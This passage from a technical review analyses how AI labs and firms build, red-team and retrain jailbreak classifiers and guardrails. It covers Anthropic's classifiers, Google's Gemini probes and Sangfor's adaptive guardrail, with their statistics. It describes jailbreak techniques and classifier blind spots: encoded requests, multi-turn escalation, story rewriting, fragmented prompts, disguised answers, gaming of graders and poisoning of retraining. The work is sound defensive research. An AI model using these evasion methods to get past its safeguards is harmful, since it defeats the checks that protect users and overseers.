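All these estimates assume correct labels, and rare harm makes small labelling errors expensive. If a labeller recognises a share r of harmful items and wrongly calls a share f of harmless items harmful, the measured rate is

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

With a true rate of 0.1%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the real one. A team that knows r and f can reverse the calculation:

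true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Pinterest applies this correction only when the labeller makes enough false positives to matter. It also estimates r and f on items drawn with the same sampling method, because labellers may make more mistakes on high-risk content than on a convenient test set.

In the example with 1,000 unflagged exchanges, a labeller who wrongly marks one in a thousand harmless exchanges as harmful would produce one harmful label on average, even if the classifier had missed nothing. That label stands for 999 exchanges and lowers estimated recall from 100% to 33%. Before accepting an unusual result, Pinterest sends experts the positive items that influenced it most. A safety team should send experts every unflagged exchange that is labelled harmful, since there will be few and each can change the estimate a lot.

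## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers and retraining from a few observed attacks

When an audit or a user's report reveals an attack that the classifier missed, the team may have only one or two examples of it, and waiting for more gives attackers time to use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies partly on updating its classifiers quickly when this happens. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a classifier can learn from so few examples. They argued that because attackers had beaten even the best fixed defences within hours of release, developers should also watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it first appears.

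### From one example to a thousand

Suppose the writing-assistant company has confirmed a single phishing request disguised as a play. Under Peng and colleagues' method, the company shows the example to a language model, which summarises how the attack works and then writes a similar one for a different harmful request. The company repeats this until it has about 1,000 synthetic variants covering many kinds of harm, then fine-tunes its classifier on these variants and ordinary prompts. It then resets the classifier's threshold to keep the old refusal rate.

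The researchers tried this on six jailbreak strategies, including one that hides the request in a code and one that works up to it over several turns. They ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests to give the defence examples to learn from, and on 100 others to test it. They used a third set of 100 to test the defence against a variant of the strategy it had never seen, such as a different code. The attacks targeted GPT-4o and two smaller open models, one from Meta's Llama 3 family and one from Mistral. Llama Guard 2 screened the prompts for all three.

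Peng and colleagues compared five defences, all of which could draw on the synthetic variants:

- fine-tuning Llama Guard 2
- having a language model write text patterns that match the attacks
- training a logistic regression on embeddings of the prompts
- showing Llama Guard 2 the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt
- adding a passage to each prompt to neutralise the attack

Fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants. The text patterns cut the rate by more than 93% on the same strategies but did much worse on the variants, as expected of a method that looks for particular strings.

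The 99.6% reduction is based on very few successful attacks. One strategy never worked against GPT-4o, so the test included only about 1,700 attacks using the same strategies that could count towards the reduction. At most seven of these still succeeded, and a few more would have doubled the success rate. The figure for unseen variants is less sensitive to chance and more relevant, because attackers change their methods once a developer blocks them.

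Adding 1,000 synthetic variants per strategy cut the share of attacks that the fine-tuned classifier let through from 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over both kinds of test. The researchers repeated the smaller sets until they were as large as the full one, so the gain came from the variety of the examples and not from longer training. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, though not every step up in capability helped. A team with limited computing would probably gain more by generating more variants than by using a better model to write them.

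Peng and colleagues' variants may have been safer to train on than the unchecked synthetic texts that made OpenAI's classifier worse in 2022. The language model that wrote them started from a known attack and a request known to be harmful, so the label was likely to be right even if the variant wouldn't have worked as a jailbreak. Language models had also improved a great deal by 2024.

### What the experiment assumes

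The experiment assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack after the model has answered. This is plausible because a slower and more expensive check can run afterwards, but that check will miss some attacks. If it detects a new kind of attack 10% of the time, attackers will use the attack ten times on average before the developer sees an example, or a hundred times if the detection rate is 1%. When one example is enough for retraining, most of the delay may come from finding that example.

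The researchers also used a language model to label which attacks had succeeded, and treated its labels as correct. If the model missed some kind of harmful answer, attacks that produced such answers would be counted as failures, and the measured success rate would be too low. A team that used the same model to select training examples would never collect those attacks.

The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, after filters including OpenAI's Moderation endpoint had removed inappropriate content. Refusals on WildChat rose only slightly after fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues say this is partly because fine-tuning adapted the classifier to WildChat itself. The test is also a weak measure of refusals on harmless text that resembles an attack. If one prompt in 10,000 is a harmless play script, a classifier could block every script and raise its overall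 refusal rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

Rapid retraining also can't undo harm already done. Peng and colleagues expect it to work best when each failure does little damage or when an attacker needs a long series of answers. If a single answer can cause serious harm, the classifier has to stop the first attempt.

### Training data written from rules

Before a classifier can be patched, it needs training data covering the harms it is meant to stop. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic produced such data for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The chemical part permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids content on acquiring restricted chemicals.

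A language model without safety training then wrote requests covering every item on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translated and paraphrased these texts and reformatted them as known jailbreaks. Another model generated new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. The team added harmless text collected from contractors to teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like. People wrote the rules, and most texts were labelled according to the rule they were written to illustrate. When the policy changes, the team can edit the list and generate new data, but any mistake in the list will affect thousands of examples.

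The first system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier gave a new score after every token (a word or part of a word) and could stop an answer midway. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got detailed answers to nearly all questions in the field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions and submitted 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,200 to 7,400.

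No report described an attack that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

For the next version, the team greatly expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds, used more varied training data and switched to a smaller model. This version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of jailbreaks made with techniques left out of its training data, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it led to 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The refusal rate rose more on questions about chemistry. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute. Human red-teamers hadn't attacked this version.

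### How Anthropic graded the attacks

A red-team report is useful for training only if the team can tell whether the attack worked. Anthropic graded answers with a rubric, a list of the key facts that an unguarded model usually includes in its answer to the same question. A language model counted how many of these facts appeared in the answer the red-teamer obtained. If unguarded answers contained eight on average, an answer with four passed.

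Some red-teamers learned to exploit the grading by rephrasing a question until it sounded innocent. Others asked for very long answers, which scored points because they covered so much material. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers had found the grading easier to beat than the classifiers. Labelling such reports as successful attacks would teach a classifier to block innocent questions and long technical answers.

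Another weakness of the red-team data, as at Redwood, was that many texts from attackers weren't successful attacks. When the researchers gave a random 10% of the questions from the exercise to a model without any safety training, only about 16% of its answers passed the rubric. Sharma and colleagues think that red-teamers had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the safeguards. Claude's own safety training lowered the rate to 14%, and the prototype's two classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. But the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so it would have stopped many attacks without recognising them.

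One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be the result of a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining on that report wouldn't have helped, because the classifier had made the right decision. So a team should check what the classifier scored before turning a report into training data.

Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got an answer to the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four spent an estimated average of 50 hours each, with a minimum of 33. Their task was easier than a real attacker's in one respect, because they got feedback from the grader on whether their answers were good enough. They needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback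 on the sixth question.

### Reading the whole exchange

Further red-teaming exposed a weakness in the design of the first system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got through. One scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, so the prompt classifier didn't detect it. The other made the model disguise its answer, so the text seemed harmless to a classifier that wasn't given the question.

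The team replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together as the model writes. This required no new labels or special training, because the existing prompt classifier already worked well when the team also showed it the answer. Training the old answer classifier on more disguised answers might have helped less, since some of those answers can't be understood without the prompt.

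The table compares this design with the old one and with two later systems that reduced its compute use. A high-risk attack is one that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives. Compute use is relative to the system with separate classifiers.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Red-team queries | Attacks per million queries | Refusals in real traffic | Cost |
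|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier appears to halve the rate of high-risk attacks, but its test found only two, which is too few to be sure. If it were no more robust than the old system, its test would still include two or fewer of the 15 attacks on these systems about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 attacks in about 993,000 queries, and a result this favourable would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The evidence that reading the whole exchange helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that any one of these systems is more robust than another.

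From the two-stage system onwards, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed red-teamers the old questions with their rubrics. The systems protected different Claude models too. Sharing the rubrics probably helped attackers, so the later systems may have faced a harder test.

The severity of the attacks followed the same trend as the rates. Four attacks on the old system got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. Participants found no such attack on the two-stage system, although experts outside the bounty programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attack.

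### Sending suspicious cases to a second classifier

The exchange classifier cost half as much again as the old system, so the team put a cheaper classifier in front of it and sent on only the suspicious exchanges, much as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. The first stage can afford many false alarms because they cost only a second check. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. In Anthropic's two-stage system, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it.

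To reduce c₁, the larger part of the total, the team replaced the first stage with a probe that reads activations Claude has already computed. This brought c₁ almost to zero. The probe forwarded 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the total fell to about 0.055, an eighth of what it had been. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

The second stage combines the two scores as log-odds, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, this kind of combination missed fewer attacks than either part alone and beat a pair of ordinary classifiers. The ordinary classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, while the probe made partly different ones. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

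A classifier that scores an answer while the model is still writing also has a problem with labels. Each label covers a whole exchange, although harm may appear only near the end. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would pull the score of the shared paragraph towards 0.5, because one copy has a harmful label and the other a harmless one. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each position t in the text a weight:

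w(t) = e^z(t) / (sum of e^z over all positions)

Here z(t) is the probe's log-odds of harm, averaged over the last 16 tokens. If the log-odds at three positions are −4, −2 and 3, the third position gets 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore learns mostly from the passage that looks harmful. If the exchange is harmless, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, and training corrects it. People only have to label the exchange as a whole, which is far quicker than marking where the harm begins.

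The paper's introduction contrasts a refusal rate of 0.05% for the final system with 0.38% for the 2025 classifiers. Most of that drop came before the redesign, since the old pair of classifiers refused only 0.073% of real traffic when the team rebuilt them for the comparison. The final system refused 0.050%, more than the two systems before it, which refused 0.038% and 0.036%. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the increase. The probe's trouble with scientific questions could be one cause, but the systems also ran at different times, so the traffic may have changed.

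A rate of 0.05% is still 500 refusals per million exchanges, and it doesn't show how many of them were mistakes.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google reached a similar design for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are harder to avoid in this field because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. Cybersecurity experts therefore chose and labelled both the short attack prompts and a set of harmless questions that resemble them, such as how a well-known breach happened.

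Google's probes read only the user's side of the conversation, including earlier turns, so unlike Anthropic's, they can't stop an answer that turns harmful. Anthropic sends every exchange above a threshold to the second classifier, whereas Google's probe decides cases with clearly high or low scores and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. Uncertainty sampling uses the same idea to choose examples for labelling, and both methods miss mistakes made with high confidence.

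Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error overlapped. The researchers measured this with a weighted average of error rates on several test sets:

error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

In the overall score, false alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2, so one extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary prompts counted as much as ten points of missed attacks on another set. These weights reflect how rare attacks are, but with them a classifier can score well overall while missing many attacks. The table shows some of the separate results for the researchers' chosen probe and for Flash on its own.

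| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

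Google kept the attacks in the last two rows out of the training data, so these rows show how the probe handles jailbreaks it hasn't been trained on. Attacks rewritten as stories, which resemble the writing-assistant company's plays, got past the probe more than 40% of the time. A language model wrote the stories, and another model checked that they drew harmful answers. Without this check, some of the misses might have been stories that had lost their harmful content.

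Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that retraining on a few story attacks and a thousand variants would fix the probe, but Kramár and colleagues didn't test this. Such a test would show whether rapid retraining works in a field where harmless requests look so much like attacks.

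Improving the probe's design was enough to catch most attacks buried in very long prompts. A simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks because the harmful passage was such a small part of the text. The chosen probe, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text, missed 3%, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. As with Anthropic's exchange classifier, changing how the classifier processes text may have helped more than labelling extra examples would have.

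### From a report to a new classifier

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report lists several ways the company finds jailbreaks that its classifiers miss: slower classifiers that check conversations afterwards, a bounty programme, and outside firms that watch public forums and black markets. Anthropic also runs the slower classifiers on the bounty programme, which shows how often they detect people known to be attacking.

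When Anthropic finds a jailbreak, it considers how widely known the method is, how much of its ability the model keeps when jailbroken, what a fix would cost and how the fix would affect ordinary users. It says it can often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days. Attacks that expose a deeper weakness may need a redesign, which takes weeks or months. Anthropic expects someone without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so a fix within ten days could interrupt the attempt. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a little help is enough.

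Cunningham and colleagues took their 7,000 test exchanges only from red-teamers whose exchanges they had never used to train classifiers, which implies that they had trained on exchanges from some other red-teamers. Splitting the data by person is a sensible precaution, since Vidgen and colleagues found that a classifier can learn an annotator's writing habits.

In a 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic invites security researchers to report jailbreaks and says that its classifiers may change in response to feedback. The post doesn't explain how a report becomes training data, or whether a person checks it first. It proposes scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easy it is to find. The total gives a severity level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can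 raise but not lower.

The new scale measures how much an answer adds to what attackers already have, whereas the rubric counted facts in the answer. A long answer full of public information might pass the rubric but would get level 0 on the new scale. The level also depends on the date. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that makes a model find a certain software flaw is serious while nobody knows about the flaw, and drops to level 0 once every scanner detects it. A team that stores these levels as labels should therefore record when it assigned them, because they can become outdated even if the text and the policy stay the same.

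Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers also deliberately block some harmless requests. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger than it was for earlier models. The classifiers distinguish four categories, from prohibited use to benign use, and block a large fraction of requests in the low-risk category so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Google made a similar choice in its weights, counting a false alarm on a harmless security question one twenty-fifth as much as one on an ordinary prompt.

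A margin like this can cause errors in later training if a team labels every blocked request as harmful. The classifier would learn to treat ordinary defensive work as an attack, and the team would have to relabel those requests before it could reduce the margin. It is safer to label requests by whether they are harmful and use the threshold only to determine which ones to block. When a user complains about a wrongly blocked request, the team can then add that request to the training data as a harmless example, even if the company keeps blocking such requests for now.

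Quick retraining also gives attackers a reason to interfere with it. Huang, Chang and colleagues found in *Rapid Poison* (June 2026) that attackers can corrupt this kind of retraining through its training data. This is one reason to have people confirm new examples before a classifier trains on them.

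## Sangfor's guardrail and the removal of most human labelling

At Sangfor, people confirm each new threat before the guardrail is trained on it, but they label almost none of the training data. Language models write the examples, label them and check the labels. Ming and colleagues describe this system, which has been Sangfor's main way of updating its guardrail since April 2026. Previously, security staff found an attack, annotators labelled new data and engineers retrained the classifier. The company could handle only three or four new threats a month this way.

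The guardrail is a small language model that gives each request or exchange a verdict, a category of harm and a written justification. Sangfor released the starting version on 30 March 2026 after training it on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. The published experiments cover six updates, each in response to a different threat.

### Finding a new threat

A new form of attack or a new category of harm can trigger an update. Security staff collect new forms of attack, such as harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, from customers, their own red-teaming, research papers and online forums. For both kinds of threat, staff write a description and supply at least 30 examples.

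New categories mostly come to light through customers. A bank, for instance, may notice gambling requests that the guardrail let through. To find categories that nobody has reported, the system also looks for traffic unlike the training data. It converts each conversation to an embedding and computes

novelty = average over the 10 nearest training examples of (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A conversation's novelty is 1 minus its average similarity to its ten nearest examples, so an average of 0.9 gives a novelty of 0.1.

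To set the threshold, the system scores every training example against the rest of the training data and takes the score that only 1% of examples exceed. It recalculates the threshold after each update, so a category stops looking new once the guardrail has learned it.

Even when traffic resembles the training data, about 1% of it will exceed the threshold. That is 10,000 of every million conversations, too many to read. The system therefore clusters these conversations and passes only clusters of at least 30 to staff, who decide whether each cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

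The 30-member rule delays the discovery of rare threats. If a threat occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the system has to process about 3 million before it can form a large enough cluster, even if every example exceeds the threshold. Some threats may never exceed it. The phishing requests disguised as plays, for example, could lie close to harmless plays in the training data.

Ming and colleagues don't report how many threats the novelty score found, or how many of its clusters were harmful. Their results are therefore better evidence of how quickly the system responds to a known threat than of whether it can find an unknown one.

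### Writing and checking the training data

The staff's written description includes a boundary between harmful and harmless text. For gambling, text is harmful if it coaches people to bet or cheat, or encourages them to gamble. Text that studies gambling, helps to regulate it or discourages it is harmless, even if it uses the same vocabulary. Language models turn the description and examples into about 4,000 training records, half of them harmful.

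A model derives rewriting rules from examples of a new form of attack and applies them to plain requests. These requests come from a pool of more than 100,000 texts that Sangfor's staff had already labelled, and each rewrite keeps the original's label. The system also rewrites harmless requests so that the guardrail doesn't learn to treat classical Chinese as a sign of harm. It discards a harmful rewrite if a reader could mistake it for a real discussion of history or literature.

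For a new category of harm, the models write texts that imitate the examples, and harmless texts on the same subject. In one pair about gas leaks, the harmful text gives confident advice that could cause an explosion, while the harmless one tells people to ventilate the room and leave. If the harmless texts were about other subjects, the guardrail could learn to block any mention of gas leaks.

A model then checks every label. A model prompted only to judge whether a text is harmful tends to give the same label to a betting guide and a warning against gambling. The system therefore turns the staff's boundary between harmful and harmless text into two sets of instructions. The model uses one to look for legitimate text among the records labelled harmful, and the other to look for disguised harm among those labelled harmless. Records that fail go back for rewriting.

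These checks can't correct a mistake in the boundary, because the models that write the records and the model that checks them use the same description. If staff forgot to exempt fiction about gamblers, the writing models might label such stories harmful and the checker would agree. Neither the main text nor the appendices report how often the checker agrees with people, or how often two people agree. At 20 seconds a record, one person could audit 200 random records in just over an hour, and finding no errors would suggest an error rate below about 1.5%.

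### Keeping what the guardrail gets wrong

The system trains on a subset of the 4,000 records. The deployed guardrail first judges each record eight times, with some randomness in its output. A record counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once, or if its average confidence in its verdicts is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps every hard record. Because the records already have labels, it can identify the guardrail's confident mistakes, which uncertainty sampling would miss.

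The verdict is the first token the guardrail writes, so the eight passes are eight draws from the same probability. If the guardrail gives the correct label a probability p, the chance of at least one error is

P = 1 − p^8

That probability is 83% when p is 0.8 and still 34% when p is 0.95. The error rule therefore selects most of the records that the confidence rule would select, plus a random selection of those on which the guardrail is fairly confident. Running the guardrail once and reading the probability it assigns to the correct label would give much the same information with an eighth of the computing.

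The system then adds some easy records, so that the guardrail doesn't forget what it already does well. For each label,

easy records kept = r × number of hard records with that label

up to the number available. The rate r is 0.5 for the label that the guardrail handles better and 0.25 for the other. On gambling, the starting version mostly missed harmful text, so the system used the higher rate for harmless text. The table shows how the guardrail performed after training on different selections of the gambling records.

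| Selection | Records | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting version) | 0 | 42.58% | 17.79% | 52.42 |
| Hard records only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
| Hard records, with the two rates reversed | 2,980 | 96.64% | 8.02% | 94.00 |
| Hard records, with the chosen rates | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% | 98.61 |
| All records | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.32 |

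The easy records clearly matter, since training on hard records alone lowered the score by more than 8 points. But training on the chosen mix may be no more accurate than training on the full set. The mix led to about 10 errors on the 756 test texts, compared with 19 for the full set, but Ming and colleagues report only one result per selection. On role-play attacks, the two scored almost the same (98.44 and 98.46). The more dependable benefit is the smaller training set, which also reduces the training needed in every later round, because each round uses all the records kept so far.

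The chosen rates also do less to balance the data than the paper's explanation suggests. The totals in the table imply that about 1,520 of the hard records were harmful and 560 harmless. Adding easy records at the chosen rates lowers the harmful share only from 73% to 69%. The easy harmless records may have helped in some other way, perhaps by keeping the guardrail accurate on ordinary text.

Ming and colleagues didn't train on 2,740 records chosen at random, so the experiment can't show that selecting the guardrail's errors was better than using fewer records. They also overstate how much dropping easy records lowered F1 on the role-play test. They report an F1 of 89.37 for hard records alone, but this is the same number they give for the share of harmful texts caught. The other figures for that test imply an F1 of about 93.6, which makes the loss about 5 points instead of 9.

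Selecting records by the guardrail's errors also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 80 of the 4,000 records have the wrong label and the guardrail classifies all 80 correctly. The system counts these as mistakes and keeps them all, so wrong labels rise from 2% of the original records to 2.9% of those kept. OpenAI's team treated a conflict between model and label as a reason to have a person recheck the record. Sangfor could do the same for the records where the guardrail most confidently disagrees with the label.

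### The release test

Sangfor's release rule requires an F1 of at least 95 on the new threat and no drop of more than 5 points on an earlier one. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new training data. After any other failure, it tries to repair the guardrail with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts and penalises missed harm more than false alarms. If the guardrail fails again, the system passes the threat to people.

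Two of the six updates needed the repair. The repair raised F1 on classical Chinese attacks from 92.65 to 96.65, and on role-play attacks from 93.46 to 98.44. In the role-play round, it also improved detection of every earlier threat, but F1 fell from 73.19 to 68.67 on a threat that the guardrail hadn't yet been trained on. The table shows the F1 for each threat in the order Sangfor added them.

| Threat | Harmful / harmless test texts | Starting version | After its own update | After all six updates |
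|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 1,039 / 898 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| False claims about territory | 2,034 / 1,795 | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 128 / 56 | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 357 / 399 | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 1,260 / 643 | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Requests written as equations | 413 / 497 | 57.95 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

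F1 is a poor measure for deciding on a release because it can stay high despite a large rise in false alarms. On the test for dangerous safety advice, a guardrail that caught all the harmful texts could wrongly flag 13 of the 56 harmless ones, or 23%, and still score above 95. The limit on regressions is also too loose to block a later update that raised false alarms on gambling from 1.5% to 8% of harmless texts. In the gambling experiment, that difference was only 4.6 points of F1.

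The release rule also leaves out general performance. Ming and colleagues tracked six public benchmarks separately. The final guardrail scored at least as well as the starting version on five and 0.24 points lower on the sixth, OpenAI's moderation data. But the gambling update lowered the score on that benchmark by 4 points before later updates recovered most of the loss. A safer rule would set separate limits for missed harm and false alarms, and measure false alarms on a random sample of customers' traffic. The paper doesn't report how much of that traffic each version wrongly blocked.

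### How far the results can be trusted

Between April and June 2026, 15 threats needed an update, and the system handled 14 of them. Each of the six published updates took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Staff spent about two hours confirming the threat and preparing the description and examples. The models then took about five hours to write the records and three to check them, and training took six hours on eight GPUs. The two updates that needed reinforcement learning took about eight more hours.

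The figure of two hours probably leaves out much of the human work. Finding attacks takes time, and so does labelling the texts for the release test. At 20 seconds each, the 1,937 test texts for classical Chinese would take nearly 11 hours to label. Ming and colleagues say people act at only two points, confirming threats and taking over failures, but they also mention a release review without explaining who does it. Staff had also already labelled the pool of 100,000 plain requests, which is partly why the system can create labelled attacks so quickly.

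The high scores aren't entirely independent evidence either. Sangfor appears to have used the same test sets to decide whether to release an update, so an update that scored below 95 would have gone back for more work. Sangfor also built the sets from its own traffic and doesn't report how many people labelled each text or how well they agreed.

Tests on published attacks give a more cautious estimate. The team reproduced two attack methods, for classical Chinese and for requests written as logical formulas, and took role-play attacks from a published collection. These sets contain only harmful texts, so there can be no false alarms, and F1 depends only on recall:

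recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

The final F1 scores of 94.03, 92.36 and 97.08 therefore mean that the guardrail caught about 89% of the classical Chinese attacks, 86% of the logical ones and 94% of the role-play ones. The starting version had caught 60%, 56% and 70% of these attacks, which weren't in the training data. The test sets can't be used to measure whether the guardrail also learned to flag harmless text written in the same styles.

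Comparisons with other companies' guardrails depend on Sangfor's policy. Its harm categories follow the content rules where it sells the product, and include damage to the country's reputation. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.88 out of 100 on false claims about territory, but its developers may never have meant it to block such claims. The low score shows that Sangfor's customers couldn't use that guardrail without changes, but it doesn't show that the guardrail fails at its own task.

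On the role-play test, the starting version of the guardrail already caught 97.4% of harmful texts but wrongly flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. The update mainly reduced these false alarms, so for this threat the harmless half of the training data was at least as important as the attacks.

The system handles only single requests and single exchanges. Ming and colleagues say that nearly all their customers' traffic takes this form. But attackers could switch to longer conversations, which usually got past Facebook's single-message classifier.

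### The failed update and the human check

The system handled every threat except one, an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the records are weak in such languages, so the records were poor, and Sangfor's staff took over after two failed attempts. The model that checks labels may well have had the same weakness. Generating more synthetic text wouldn't have solved the problem. Singapore's RabakBench team brought in professional translators for a similar reason.

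As intended, the release test stopped Sangfor from releasing a guardrail that hadn't learned the threat. But such a test needs examples with trusted labels in the same language. If a company uses the same weak models to write both its training data and its test, the guardrail may pass by learning the models' mistakes.

Ming and colleagues could let the novelty score start an update automatically, but they keep a person in charge of that step to keep the examples clean and make the system hard to poison. Huang and colleagues demonstrated that poisoning is a risk with rapid retraining. Mistakes at this stage also have large effects, because 30 examples lead to about 4,000 training records. For example, if a bank launches a new product, customers' questions about it could form a new cluster. Without a person to recognise the cluster as harmless, the system might train the guardrail to block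 those questions.

Some of these decisions are also about policy. Embedding distances can show that a group of texts is new, but a person has to decide whether the company should forbid them. At Sangfor, that person also draws the boundary that determines every label in the round.

### What other systems leave to people

Other adaptive guardrails divide the work between people and models differently.

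| System | Source of new examples | Source of labels | Regular human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sangfor | Customers, security staff and unusual traffic | Models following a boundary written by staff | Confirming threats and handling failures |
| AdaptiveGuard | Prompts unlike the training data | Known attacks in tests, with no method given for live traffic | None described |
| DARWIN | A program that invents attacks | Public datasets | None described |
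| GuardrailAgent | Public datasets, research papers and caught attacks | The datasets, or a check on the model's answers | None |
| Persona Guardrail | Traffic, errors and new attacks | A stronger model, with people settling disagreements | Reviewing labels and approving updates |

*AdaptiveGuard* uses novelty itself as the signal to retrain. For each prompt, the system takes a list of numbers f from inside the classifier and measures its distance from the average safe example and the average unsafe one:

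distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is the average for one class, and Σ describes how much the training examples vary in each direction. A difference counts for less in a direction where the examples vary a lot. If both distances exceed a threshold, the system treats the prompt as new and updates a small part of the classifier.

In Sangfor's own tests, the system recognised 95.5% of prompts from ten attack methods as new. The classifier then needed a median of two training prompts per method to reach its best detection rate. Both results probably overstate the system's performance. The training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, so long attack templates may have looked new because of their length. Many attacks of the same kind also share a template, which makes them easy to learn from a couple of examples.

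Updating only a small part of the classifier helped prevent forgetting. When the developers updated the whole model instead, F1 on familiar prompts was about 5 points lower.

Harmless prompts that look new are a larger problem. The reported precision and recall imply that the system flagged about 3.5% of familiar prompts as new. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and real traffic has a similar rate of false alarms, about 37 harmless prompts would trigger an update for every attack that did. The developers trained only on prompts they already knew to be attacks, so their results don't show what the classifier would learn if no person separated the harmless prompts from the attacks.

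The method can also miss harm expressed in ordinary language. When Ming and colleagues tested it, it didn't flag any false claims about territory or dangerous safety advice, so it never retrained on them. Its F1 was 18.80 and 70.05 on these threats, but at least 92.52 on the three forms of attack. However, people had already confirmed the threats for Sangfor's system, so the test didn't compare two novelty detectors, and Ming and colleagues don't show that their own novelty score would have found those two categories without that help.

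*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to invent attacks and train a guardrail on them. The program keeps a growing collection of ways to disguise prompts and tries them against the current guardrail. It disguises both harmful and harmless prompts from public datasets, and each disguised prompt keeps its original label. This avoids new human labelling as long as the disguise doesn't change the underlying request.

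The resulting guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts on nine benchmarks. A guardrail trained on a fixed set of attacks from the program's final version caught 89.6%, so generating new attacks during training helped. The harmless training prompts were also needed. The guardrail let through 80% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but only 59% when Qi and colleagues stopped disguising the harmless training prompts, and 25% when they removed those prompts altogether.

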